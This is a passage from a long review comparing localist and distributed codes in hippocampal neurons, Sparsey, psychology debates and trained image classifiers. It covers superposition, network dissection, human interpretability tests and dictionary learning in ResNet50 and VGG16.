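*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) analysed recordings of 721 neurons from 24 people who were remembering pictures from five categories. For each category, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the category from the spikes, then counted the neurons the model did not use. In the preprint, these made up only 19 to 28 per cent on average, so most of the recorded neurons contributed to predicting each category. However, individual neurons contributed only at certain moments, and about 65 to 79 per cent of the time intervals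 played no part in predicting a given category. Counting a neuron's spikes without regard to their timing could miss this information.

These results do not contradict Waydo's estimate. A cell that responds to a few particular animals also carries some information about whether a picture shows an animal, so a model can use its responses to predict the category. The study is good evidence that many hippocampal neurons help distinguish broad categories, but it did not test whether single cells or populations represent individual people or objects.

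### Sets of cells that are active together

A Sparsey code is a whole set of cells, so an electrode that picks up only a few neurons cannot record a full code. Rinkus therefore uses calcium images that Kenichi Ohki and colleagues published in 2005. They filmed the visual cortex of a rat while striped patterns drifted across a screen. Scattered cells in an area about the size of a macrocolumn switched on and off together. One set responded to leftward movement and another to rightward, and some cells belonged to both sets. Rinkus interprets the two sets as overlapping codes in which each active cell has won the competition in its minicolumn.

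The images fit this account, but they also fit simpler ones. Bars moving left and bars moving right can both be vertical, so a cell that prefers vertical bars, whatever their direction, would respond to both. Dedicated orientation cells would therefore produce the same overlap. The simultaneous switching also doesn't show that the cells form a single code, because a hundred cells that each prefer the same stimulus would all become active when it appears.

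The images also do not show minicolumns, so they cannot confirm that each minicolumn has a single winner. In the 2016 paper, Rinkus reproduces an image from a cat and adds a hexagon to suggest where the edge of the macrocolumn might be. The paper also cites films by Alexander Sadovsky and Jason MacLean, in which groups of several to hundreds of neurons turn on and off together. Rinkus says only that such films provide "some support", and hopes that faster, voltage-sensitive sensors will allow a better test. If each group lay within one macrocolumn, the variation in size would be hard to reconcile with Sparsey's prediction of about 70 active cells every time.

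A cat's visual cortex also has columns of cells that prefer the same orientation. If several cells in a minicolumn respond to an edge at the same time, the minicolumn has more than one winner. Sparsey could allow for shared preferences if the cells took turns, with small differences between edges determining which one fired. Testing this would require recording every cell in a minicolumn at once, precisely enough to separate their spikes.

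*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2018) reports very sparse activity in a large population of neurons near the surface of the primary visual cortex, recorded with calcium imaging in awake monkeys. This rules out a dense code in that layer, but it doesn't distinguish a localist code from a sparse distributed one, because both can have few active cells. A more distinctive test would be to show an animal the same moving edge after different images. Sparsey predicts that the edge will activate a different set of cells in each learned context, and a fixed preference for orientation would not explain such a change.

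### What the psychologists disagree about

Researchers disagree about localist coding partly because they define it differently. Page calls a model localist if every familiar item of a given kind, such as a face, has at least one unit that responds to it more strongly than to anything else. That peak response must also signal the item to later stages. The unit may respond weakly to other faces, and one face may have several units. Page also allows a "unit" to be a group of cells or a minicolumn.

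On this definition, a dedicated unit need not be readable. An observer can't tell whether a moderate response comes from a lookalike, and can't recognise a peak without knowing the cell's maximum. Recordings of responses alone also can't settle whether the definition applies. If a billion neurons responded to 30,000 familiar things with random strengths, about 33,000 neurons would respond most strongly to each thing by chance. Whether those neurons were localist would depend on how later cells used their peaks, which a recording of the neurons' activity does not show.

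The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells in a 2009 article, likewise distinguishes what a neuron responds to from what it "codes for". Plaut and McClelland argue that this confuses how a network's activity represents items with where the network stores its knowledge. In their standard definition, a code is localist if units and items correspond one to one in the activity they produce. They think Bowers is really asking where knowledge is stored, which is in the network's connection strengths. In the reading model with letter and word units, activity at the letter level is distributed with respect to words, but the knowledge of each word is localised, because removing the one unit for "time" is enough to stop the model from recognising it as a word. So far, the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

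According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things in Waydo's estimate might all be the same person. They reply that the estimate concerns distinct things. They argue that if each cell responded to only one thing and *a* were 0.2 per cent, there could be no more than 500 things in total, which they consider far too few. Their arithmetic is correct, but 500 might be enough if the cells store only a few hundred recent or familiar things, as Waydo and colleagues allow.

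Plaut and McClelland also object that it is unclear what would count as one thing, a problem that counting neurons would not resolve. Bowers can recognise a slice of toast he has never seen before, so he cannot be relying on a cell dedicated to that slice. A localist could assign a unit to toast in general, but there are many kinds of toast, and some of the differences matter in some situations. Giving every remembered slice its own unit would not help, because recognising a new slice would then depend on many of those units together, which is a distributed representation.

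In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers takes Plaut and McClelland to be arguing that the brain has too few neurons to code for every experience. Bowers replies that the theory has only ever concerned familiar items, and that nobody has claimed there are individual neurons for unfamiliar words, novel faces or novel thoughts. This answers the argument and removes the need for a cell for each new slice of toast. But it does not explain which familiar categories have their own cell, or how the brain represents a new slice as different from earlier ones.

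Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, goes further than Page or Bowers and argues that localist codes are widespread throughout the brain. Roy calls a unit localist if its activity has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, which is close to saying that the unit can be read. An earlier paper, *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites a human neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey's face, written name and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg. That neuron seems readable within the set of pictures tested, but if Waydo's estimate is right, it probably responds to dozens of other stimuli.

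Roy concludes that there is no evidence for distributed representation in the brain. This conclusion is largely a matter of definition, because Roy counts only dense codes as distributed and accepts that the brain stores memories in sparse ones. Plaut and McClelland deny that their approach requires dense codes. They treat the number of active neurons and the similarity of the things each neuron responds to as separate questions. In rodents, for example, a hippocampal cell that marks one location can mark an unrelated location in a very similar enclosure, so cells in a sparse code can have several unrelated meanings.

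Roy's main evidence is the columns of the cortex, whose cells share a preference for a feature such as an edge at one orientation. Roy interprets the columns as searching in parallel, each comparing the input with its own feature, and argues that a distributed code would be too slow for this. Rinkus makes the opposite claim about speed, although a localist group and a Sparsey mac of fixed size can both find a match in fixed time. The columns support a localist code for simple features. For whole objects, Roy quotes Tanaka's conclusion that most inferotemporal cells represent features and that it takes a combination of cells to represent an object.

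## What single units respond to in trained image classifiers

HMAX was designed to have one template per unit, and Sparsey was designed to have overlapping codes. Nobody chooses the code for an ordinary image classifier. Its weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce the number of wrong labels the network gives to a large set of photographs, regardless of which code it uses. The usual set is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "Monarch butterfly" and "school bus".

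AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that many researchers have studied unit by unit, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each convolutional unit draws on many channels, and a rectifier (ReLU) turns any negative sum into 0. Three of the convolutional layers then take the maximum over neighbouring positions, as HMAX's C layers do. An S2 unit in HMAX compares its inputs with a stored template, whereas inputs to a classifier unit can count as evidence for or against its feature. The last layer is localist by design, with one unit for each of the 1,000 classes, but what the hidden layers do is an open question.

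### Why training may produce shared units

*Toy Models of Superposition* investigates this with networks small enough to draw. One of them has to store five features in two hidden units and then recover them. Each feature is a number that is either 0 (absent) or a random value between 0 and 1. If *x* is the list of five features, the network computes

*h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *h* holds the activations of the two hidden units, *x*′ is the network's estimate of the features, and *b* is a set of adjustable constants. Each feature has its own direction in the two-dimensional space of *h*. Training reduces the squared error of the estimates, with errors on some features weighted more heavily than others.

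What the network stores depends on how often the features occur:

- If all five are always present, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three.
- If each is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, in two pairs that point in opposite directions.
- If each is absent 90 per cent of the time, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

The drawback is interference, meaning that one feature's activity changes the estimates of others. In a regular pentagon, the overlap between two directions is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Suppose that all the directions have length 1 and that every constant in *b* is −0.31. If one feature is present at full strength, its estimate is 0.69 and the other four are 0, because the constant cancels the small positive overlaps and the rectifier removes the negative ones. Two neighbouring features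 are also recovered, each with an estimate of 1. But if two features that are not neighbours are present, both their estimates fall to 0, and the only positive estimate is 0.31, for the absent feature between them. This false detection is like the "ghost" items in Földiák's dense codes.

Such errors matter less when features are rare. If each of the five features is absent from 90 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is absent from 80 per cent, that rises to about 26 per cent. Without the rectifier, the interference would always outweigh the benefit of storing extra features, so the network would keep only two, however rare they were.

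Features that often occur together should therefore tend to get their own dimensions. An older result from recurrent networks, which process items in sequence, is consistent with this. Bowers and colleagues trained such networks to remember words, and some units became perfectly selective for one letter or word, but only when the networks had to remember several words at once.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) have since worked out how many features such a network can recover. They use the same formula with features that are either on or off, and count a success only if the network identifies exactly which ones are on. With 10,000 features on 1,000 units, some pair of features must overlap by at least 0.03. If no pair overlaps by more than that and 17 features are on, an absent feature can pick up at most 17 × 0.03 = 0.51, while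 a present one keeps at least 1 − 16 × 0.03 = 0.52, so a threshold between the two always separates them. With 18 features on, this separation is no longer guaranteed.

That is the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up as harmfully as possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for the best arrangements, the worst-case limit grows with the square root of the number of units. For random combinations of features, the limit is much higher and grows almost in proportion to the number of units. A classifier could therefore hold many more features than units and rarely confuse them, although most of its units would each have to represent several features.

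Features may also share dimensions because they are related. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental interference, between features that share space only because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, between features that are related. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails are opposite ends of a line at right angles to it. The five features fit into three dimensions, and the right angle keeps the hand signs from interfering with the coin. The researchers prove that in toy networks, once features have used up all the available space, the features form separate groups like these.

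None of this proves that real classifiers use superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what carries over to them. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for signs of it in an early layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. They sorted the activity patterns of the layer's 256 units into clusters and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. By an automated measure, the five images that most strongly activated a direction were more alike, on average, than the five that most strongly activated a single unit. So some features probably do not line up with single units. But the result was about the same with 128 directions as with 256 or 512, so it doesn't show that the layer holds more features than units.

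### Polysemantic units without distributed features

Polysemantic units can occur without superposition, as in a rotated code, and either can occur without distributed features.

For example, in a layer with ten units and five features, cat faces and car fronts might activate the same unit while several others go unused. That unit is polysemantic, even though the layer has spare units and each feature uses only one. Superposition can also occur without distributed features, as when a single unit's activation rises for one feature and falls for another.

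The toy network's hidden units have no rectifiers, so rotating its feature directions does not change its estimates, and training does not favor directions that line up with the units. Most hidden units in a classifier do have rectifiers, so a rotation would change what they compute. This makes features more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

An observer's categories can also make a unit look more mixed than it is. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The first might detect a four-legged body and the second a smooth pale shape, in which case each unit responds to one feature that our categories divide in two.

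Some units respond to a mix of features, and their inputs from the layer below can show how the mix arises. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image patches that most strongly activate a unit, then groups them by which units in the layer below contributed. If cat faces and car fronts reach the unit through different inputs, the method splits it into two units, each with its own share of the weights. Their activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation, so the network still computes the same function. In the original network, later layers receive only this sum, as does anyone who reads that unit alone.

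### The dispute over object detectors

In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported that classifiers contain "object detectors", hidden units that respond to one kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested that claim in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran ImageNet through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 photographs it labelled correctly, and measured 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers: the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) and the first two fully connected layers (fc6 and fc7).

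The table compares several measures of how selective a unit is for a class. Most of them depend on an activation threshold, above which the unit counts as signalling the class. Recall is the share of the class's images that activate the unit above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images that leave it below. The last column gives the results for unit 1199 in layer fc6, which responds preferentially to Monarch butterflies.

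| Measure | Definition | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does | No |
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that belong to one class | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | Class average minus average for all other images, divided by the sum of the two | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class's images that are stronger than every other image | 0.08 at most |
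| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the best threshold | 0.82 |

Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. Unit 1199 easily passes, since 59 of its 60 strongest images show Monarchs. But a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 1,182 of the 1,241 Monarchs in the test set, or 95 per cent. Seventy-two Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

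Precision depends only on the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly, so it can't show how the unit responds to the rest of a class. An ImageNet class has up to 1,300 images. A unit that responds to all 1,300 and to nothing else has a precision of 1, but so does a unit that responds strongly to 60 of them and responds to the other 1,240 as it does to images from other classes.

Class-conditional mean selectivity, which Ari Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a different weakness. It can be high even when some images from other classes activate the unit strongly, because many units give 0 for most images, which keeps the average for other classes low. Unit 1199, for example, gave 0 for about 83 per cent of images. A value of 0.9 means that the unit's average activation for one class is 19 times its average for all other images. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored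 above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One of the 1,487 scored 0.94, yet no class supplied more than 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly.

A unit can score highly for unrelated classes. Unit 0 in fc7 has a mean selectivity of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutan is the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly. In all three layers, the average score for a unit's second-best class was nearly as high as for its best.

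No hidden unit met the localist standard. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for another unit selective for Monarchs, so at least one non-Monarch image activated that unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch images did.

Gale and colleagues also report that more than 99 per cent of the images above unit 1199's best threshold were not Monarchs. They call this a false-alarm rate, but the usual false-alarm rate, which their paper also defines, is the share of all non-Monarch images that pass the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, that share can't exceed 18 per cent. The two figures differ because the test set has about 580 other images for every Monarch. In a test with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, the threshold would classify about 91 per cent of images correctly.

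The same study tested units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16, a later and deeper classifier than AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) had identified these units as bus detectors. Gale and colleagues showed them 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 belonged to one of three bus classes. No unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most strongly, and one with an especially good score in the earlier work had none. By chance, though, fewer than one bus would be expected in the top 100, so the better units clearly responded preferentially to buses.

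The GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had 25 such bus units in a single layer, so buses would not have had one dedicated unit even if all 25 had been accurate.

These results show that hidden units are poor detectors of ImageNet classes, but the units could still be good detectors of other features. Gale and colleagues accept that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were an orange and black pattern, the unit might detect it reliably and still miss butterflies with folded wings. The code could then be localist for patterns but distributed for objects.

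### What network dissection measures

Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by testing units against many kinds of feature. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark which pixels show the concept. The method has four steps:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
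2. Keep only the strongest 0.5 per cent of those activations.
3. Compare the regions they cover with the pixels labelled for each concept. The score is the area that belongs to both, divided by the area that belongs to either.
4. If the best score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The threshold is low. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions had the same total area, only about 8 per cent of that area would need to overlap. This helps explain how a unit could be classed as a bus detector and then do badly when Gale and colleagues tested it on whole photographs.

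Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones. A later layer could reverse the rotation, so it loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. This is the most informative result, and it doesn't depend on exactly where the threshold lies.

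The rotation made a difference, so training had evidently lined up many features with single units, at least in part. This suggests that an earlier study's finding of no difference between single units and random combinations of units does not hold generally. The experiment does not show that those units and features match one-to-one.

Training methods affected how well features aligned with single units. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, reduced the number of detectors, although the network was slightly more accurate with it. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for features to rotate away from the units. Increasing conv5 from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

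The best-known readable units are the curve detectors in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which receive input from edge units in early layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites them as units that clearly correspond to a feature, and notes that similar ones appear in other sufficiently advanced vision models. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a few of them in great detail to answer people who doubted that any unit detects an understandable property. However, curves are simple features, and a few well-understood units do not show what is typical of a layer.

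### Whether people can recognise a unit's feature

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) took a fairer sample in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine models, and about 30 people judged each unit. In each trial, a person saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then had to pick which of two new images activated it more.

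People were right about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. None had units that were easier to recognise than GoogLeNet's, even though larger models have more units to dedicate to features.

The 80 per cent accuracy was for new images from the extremes of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, at about the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply. People did little better than chance when their examples were computer-generated images instead of photographs. They could often tell what excites a unit most, but not what its more ordinary activity means. HMAX's S2 units have the same limitation.

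Units that respond to few images were no easier to recognise than units that respond to many. This fits Földiák's view that the number of active units matters less than what each one means.

The test also inflates the scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran it with the nine strongest images replaced by nine from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about its feature. People still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, apparently by ruling out whichever image looked like the weakest examples, and 53.6 per cent of the time for a vision transformer, a newer type of model. The original scores were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer. The transformer's original score is therefore slightly further above its new baseline than ResNet-50's, so small differences between models in the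 2023 results mean little.

Testing every unit with people would be far too expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the people with a program that estimates how similar two images look. Its scores for single units correlated at 0.80 with human scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The program was also used to predict which units in two models people would find easiest and hardest to interpret, and later tests with people matched the predictions.

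They applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet ranked first for how recognisable its units were. More accurate classifiers tended to have less recognisable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human tests, which covered a smaller sample, had found no clear trend. The best units were about equally recognisable in every model, and the models differed mainly in how many of their units were close to unrecognisable.

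Wider layers had more recognisable units, which would be expected if a shortage of units forces features to share them. But wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth, so this is only suggestive. In a ResNet-50, the average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

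In 2017, Bau and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with more detectors in deeper and more accurate networks. They counted how many different concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer, not the share of units that were detectors. ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in that layer and AlexNet has 256, so a larger network could have both more detectors and a larger share of unreadable units.

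According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have increasingly turned from single units to directions and other patterns across many units, because single units are so often polysemantic.

### Localist, distributed or mixed, layer by layer

Trained classifiers mix localist and distributed codes, in proportions that change from layer to layer. The most complete data are for AlexNet and come from two tests with people. Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in a version trained on places, and counted the unit as interpretable if people agreed with an earlier written description. Gale and colleagues used a version trained on ImageNet. They showed people 100 computer-generated images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common.

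| Layer | Units | Interpretable from image patches | At least 80% of people saw a common object |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 59% | – |
| conv2 | 256 | 49% | – |
| conv3 | 384 | 64% | – |
| conv4 | 384 | 67% | – |
| conv5 | 256 | 76% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 4,096 | – | 3.1% |
| fc8 (output) | 1,000 | – | 59.3% |

The two results for conv5 differ widely, mostly because the tests set different standards. A unit that responds to stripes could pass the first test but not the second, in which people had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. Generated images are also hard to recognise. Only 59 per cent of the output units passed the second test, although each stands for a class by design. The second column of percentages therefore underestimates how many units have a clear meaning.

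Early convolutional layers seem to use a partly localist code for simple features. Colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, and GoogLeNet has curve detectors. But people could not confirm a meaning for roughly half the units in these layers. The automated scores for the 835 models start high in the first layers, fall over the next fifth of the network, then rise steadily until they drop again near the end.

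By conv5, many units favour particular objects or parts, and the rotation experiment shows that this is not an artifact of how people inspect the units. The code for whole objects is still distributed, because several units respond to the same kind of object and each also responds to other things. In fc6 and fc7, no unit that Gale and colleagues tested separates one class from the rest, so identifying an object takes many units together.

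The output layer is localist, with one unit for each class, but more than one unit is active at a time. Every class gets some probability, so an observer has to compare all 1,000 units to find the predicted class.

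## Units against learned dictionaries in ResNet50 and VGG16

Many hidden units in a classifier respond to a mix of features, but the features may still be recognisable across many units. Dictionary learning finds patterns of activity that recur across a layer and describes each image as a combination of them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find such patterns easier to recognise than the features of single units.

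### Activations as codes times a dictionary

Suppose a table *A* holds the activations of one layer, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Dictionary learning approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

*A* ≈ *ZD*

*D* is the dictionary. Each of its rows is a dictionary element, which lists how strongly every unit takes part in one recurring pattern. *Z* contains the codes. Each row of *Z* gives one image's coefficients, which show how much of each element the image contains. With *k* elements, the activation of unit *j* is roughly

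*a*ⱼ = *z*₁*D*₁ⱼ + *z*₂*D*₂ⱼ + … + *z*ₖ*D*ₖⱼ

A polysemantic unit is then one with large entries in several unrelated elements.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the squared error ‖*A* − *ZD*‖² over *Z* and *D*, with no negative numbers in either. Because one element can't cancel part of another, the method tends to describe an image as a sum of parts. The algorithm alternates between solving for *Z* with *D* fixed and solving for *D* with *Z* fixed. It settles on a good solution, but not necessarily the best one.

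Colin and colleagues used a version of NMF that Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CRAFT*. It normally takes images that a network gives the same label, cuts them into crops and averages each unit's activation over all positions in a crop. Because of the averaging, the same element can include grass at the top of an image and at the bottom. For images that one ResNet50 labelled "chain saw", the elements seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

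Other methods use the same formula with different constraints. K-means clustering follows the one-active rule, assigning each image to exactly one element. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the elements to be perpendicular but allows negative numbers. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) compared the three methods on several classifiers. The table gives their averages for ten image classes in the last hidden layer of ResNet50.

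| Method | Coefficients equal to zero | Relative error | Change in elements between subsets of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 95% | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 44% | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 0% | 0.54 | 0.38 |

K-means reproduces the activations least accurately because it can't combine elements. PCA is the most accurate, but every coefficient is active for every image, and its elements depend heavily on which images it is fitted to. NMF is a compromise, though its codes are not very sparse here, since more than half the coefficients are above zero.

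### A localist code in new coordinates

Suppose a layer has three units. A cat face produces the activations (1, 1, 0), a car front (0, 1, 1) and a leaf (1, 0, 1). Every unit responds to two unrelated features, so none can be read on its own. An image with a full-strength cat face and a half-strength leaf produces (1.5, 1, 0.5). If the three patterns are the dictionary elements, the method codes this image as (1, 0, 0.5), where the numbers are the strengths of the cat face, car front and leaf.

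Each dictionary element is spread over several units, but each feature now has its own coefficient. Dictionary learning has turned a distributed code into a localist one in new coordinates. The new code doesn't follow the one-active rule, because the cat face and the leaf are both active. It needn't be sparse either, since a code with more than half its coefficients active is still localist if each coefficient stands for one feature.

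In both versions of the Colin study, each test concerns a single number, either a unit's activation or a dictionary element's coefficient. The terms used in the first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), can obscure this. That version contrasts "local" units with "sparse distributed" representations and urges researchers to move from the first to the second. The 2026 version uses the clearer terms "neuron-based" and "dictionary-based".

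However, an observer needs the activity of the whole layer to get that coefficient. In the example, the coefficient for the cat face is (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₃)/2, which requires all three activations. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the layer's activity. The dictionary has the same function as the list of codes that an observer of Sparsey needs, but CRAFT infers the dictionary from activity.

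The next layer can use these coefficients even though the network doesn't compute them as a separate step. If a later unit gives the three units weights of ½, ½ and −½, its weighted sum is 1 for a cat face and 0 for a car front or a leaf. In general, the weight a later unit gives to an element is the dot product of the element and the unit's incoming weights. A later layer can therefore combine distributed features into more complex ones without first giving each feature its own unit.

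The example also shows why an accurate dictionary may not be the right one. The elements (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the three original units, also reproduce every image perfectly. Their only disadvantage is that a lone cat face needs two active coefficients instead of one. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe this as a general problem, in which many dictionaries can reproduce the same activations equally well and reconstruction error can't be used to tell which one is meaningful. CRAFT uses far fewer elements than there are units, which excludes the trivial dictionary but can leave others that fit equally well.

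### Splitting an element into simpler ones

If an element is hard to understand, CRAFT can also look for simpler features behind it. It takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest coefficients for that element and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues reason that a classifier gradually merges the images of a class over successive layers, so one late element may blend patterns that an earlier layer still separates.

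In one test, people saw five crops from one class, four of which shared an element, and tried to pick the odd one out. Chance was 20 per cent. Machine-learning experts were right 70 per cent of the time for the original elements and 75 per cent for the simpler ones. Other people were right 61 and 67 per cent of the time, and only their improvement was statistically significant. In another test, both groups judged about three times in four that a crop fitted better with images of the simpler element than with images of the original.

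The simpler elements therefore seem somewhat more coherent. But the method shows only which earlier patterns occur in the same crops as the later one. In HMAX, an S2 unit's formula specifies which C1 units it combines. To find out which earlier patterns a CRAFT element combines, researchers would have to trace the weights between the two layers or change the earlier patterns and measure the effect on the later one.

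### How the comparison worked

Colin and colleagues started with 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50. They based this selection on the random sample in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, replacing some units with their counterparts in the next layer because NMF can't handle negative activations. They then found a dictionary element to compare with each unit:

1. They took the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly, out of a set of 50,000.
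2. They used CRAFT to fit a dictionary of ten elements to the layer's activity for those images.
3. They chose the element that most often had the highest coefficient.
4. They ranked the images by their coefficients for that element.

The third step affects how fair the comparison is. An element chosen at random might represent only noise, which would disadvantage dictionaries. Choosing the element that mattered most to the network's decisions would have favoured dictionaries, because nobody had chosen the units that way.

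The task was the same as in the 2023 study. Participants saw a panel of nine strongly activating images and a panel of nine weakly activating ones, and chose between two new images. Each person completed 40 trials, either all with units or all with elements. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed them successfully.

Experiment I used this task unchanged. The task's weakness is that the two panels may show different kinds of objects. If the weakly activating images are all monkeys, for example, a participant can reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the unit responds to.

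Experiment II tried to prevent this. For each set of strongly activating images, the researchers looked for nine images with matching category labels among the 400 that activated the unit or element least. If they couldn't find enough, they tried broader categories. They excluded one unit because even the broader categories didn't provide enough matches. Experiment III repeated the controlled test with VGG16.

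### What people could recognise

People did better with dictionary elements in all three experiments. The margins in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Model | Category control | Units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 |

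In the second experiment, the error rate fell from about one in four with units to one in seven with elements. This agrees with the automated comparison by Klindt and colleagues, which found some directions in an early layer of the same kind of network more coherent than single units. The advantage also extends beyond NMF. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that principal components are significantly more interpretable than single units in networks like AlexNet. PCA produces dense codes, so the advantage doesn't seem to require sparse coefficients.

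The gap in ResNet50 nearly doubled once the researchers controlled for category. Scores for units fell by 2.6 points, as one would expect if category had been helping people guess. The control doesn't explain why scores for elements rose by 1.6 points, but a change of that size could be due to chance.

These differences are four to nine points, and single units already score well above chance. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83 per cent for units in ResNet50, about four points higher than in Experiment I, with the same task and a very similar set of units. That difference is nearly as large as the one between units and elements in Experiment I, which suggests that the exact percentages depend on the participants and units. It doesn't undermine the comparison between units and elements, because both conditions used the same procedure and recruited people in the same way.

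### Depth and importance

Elements from deeper layers were easier to recognise. The correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.35 for elements in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth.

It is plausible that the advantage grows with depth, since deeper units may combine more patterns, but the correlations are weak evidence for this. Depth explains only 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in how recognisable the elements are. Showing that the advantage grows would also require testing whether the correlations for units and elements differ. With about 80 units and 80 elements, correlations of 0.24 and 0.38 could easily differ by chance. The contrast in ResNet50 is larger but still not decisive if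 one treats the units and elements as separate samples.

A dictionary element that people recognise may also be irrelevant to the network's decision, because the dictionary is learned to reproduce a layer's activity, whether or not the network uses that activity. In an example from Fel and colleagues, grass in pictures of St Bernards may account for much of a layer's activity but contribute little to the decision.

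Colin and colleagues set each dictionary element's coefficient to zero for its 300 most activating images, did the same for the units, and measured how far the network's output score fell. In ResNet50, the average difference between an element and its matching unit was 0.0002, which was not significant. In VGG16, elements mattered slightly more, by 0.002. The 2024 version had reported that models rely significantly more on the distributed features, but the later results support only the weaker claim that these features are at least as important as the units.

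### How far an element spreads over units

Axis alignment measures how nearly an element coincides with a single unit. Colin and colleagues used a formula that the computer scientist Patrik Hoyer had devised for measuring sparsity. For an element with entries *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, one for each of the layer's *n* units, the score is

(√*n* − *s*) / (√*n* − 1), where *s* = Σ|*d*ⱼ| / √(Σ*d*ⱼ²)

If *m* units take part equally in the element and the others don't take part, *s* is √*m*. The score ranges from 1 when only one unit takes part (*s* = 1) to 0 when all *n* units take part equally (*s* = √*n*).

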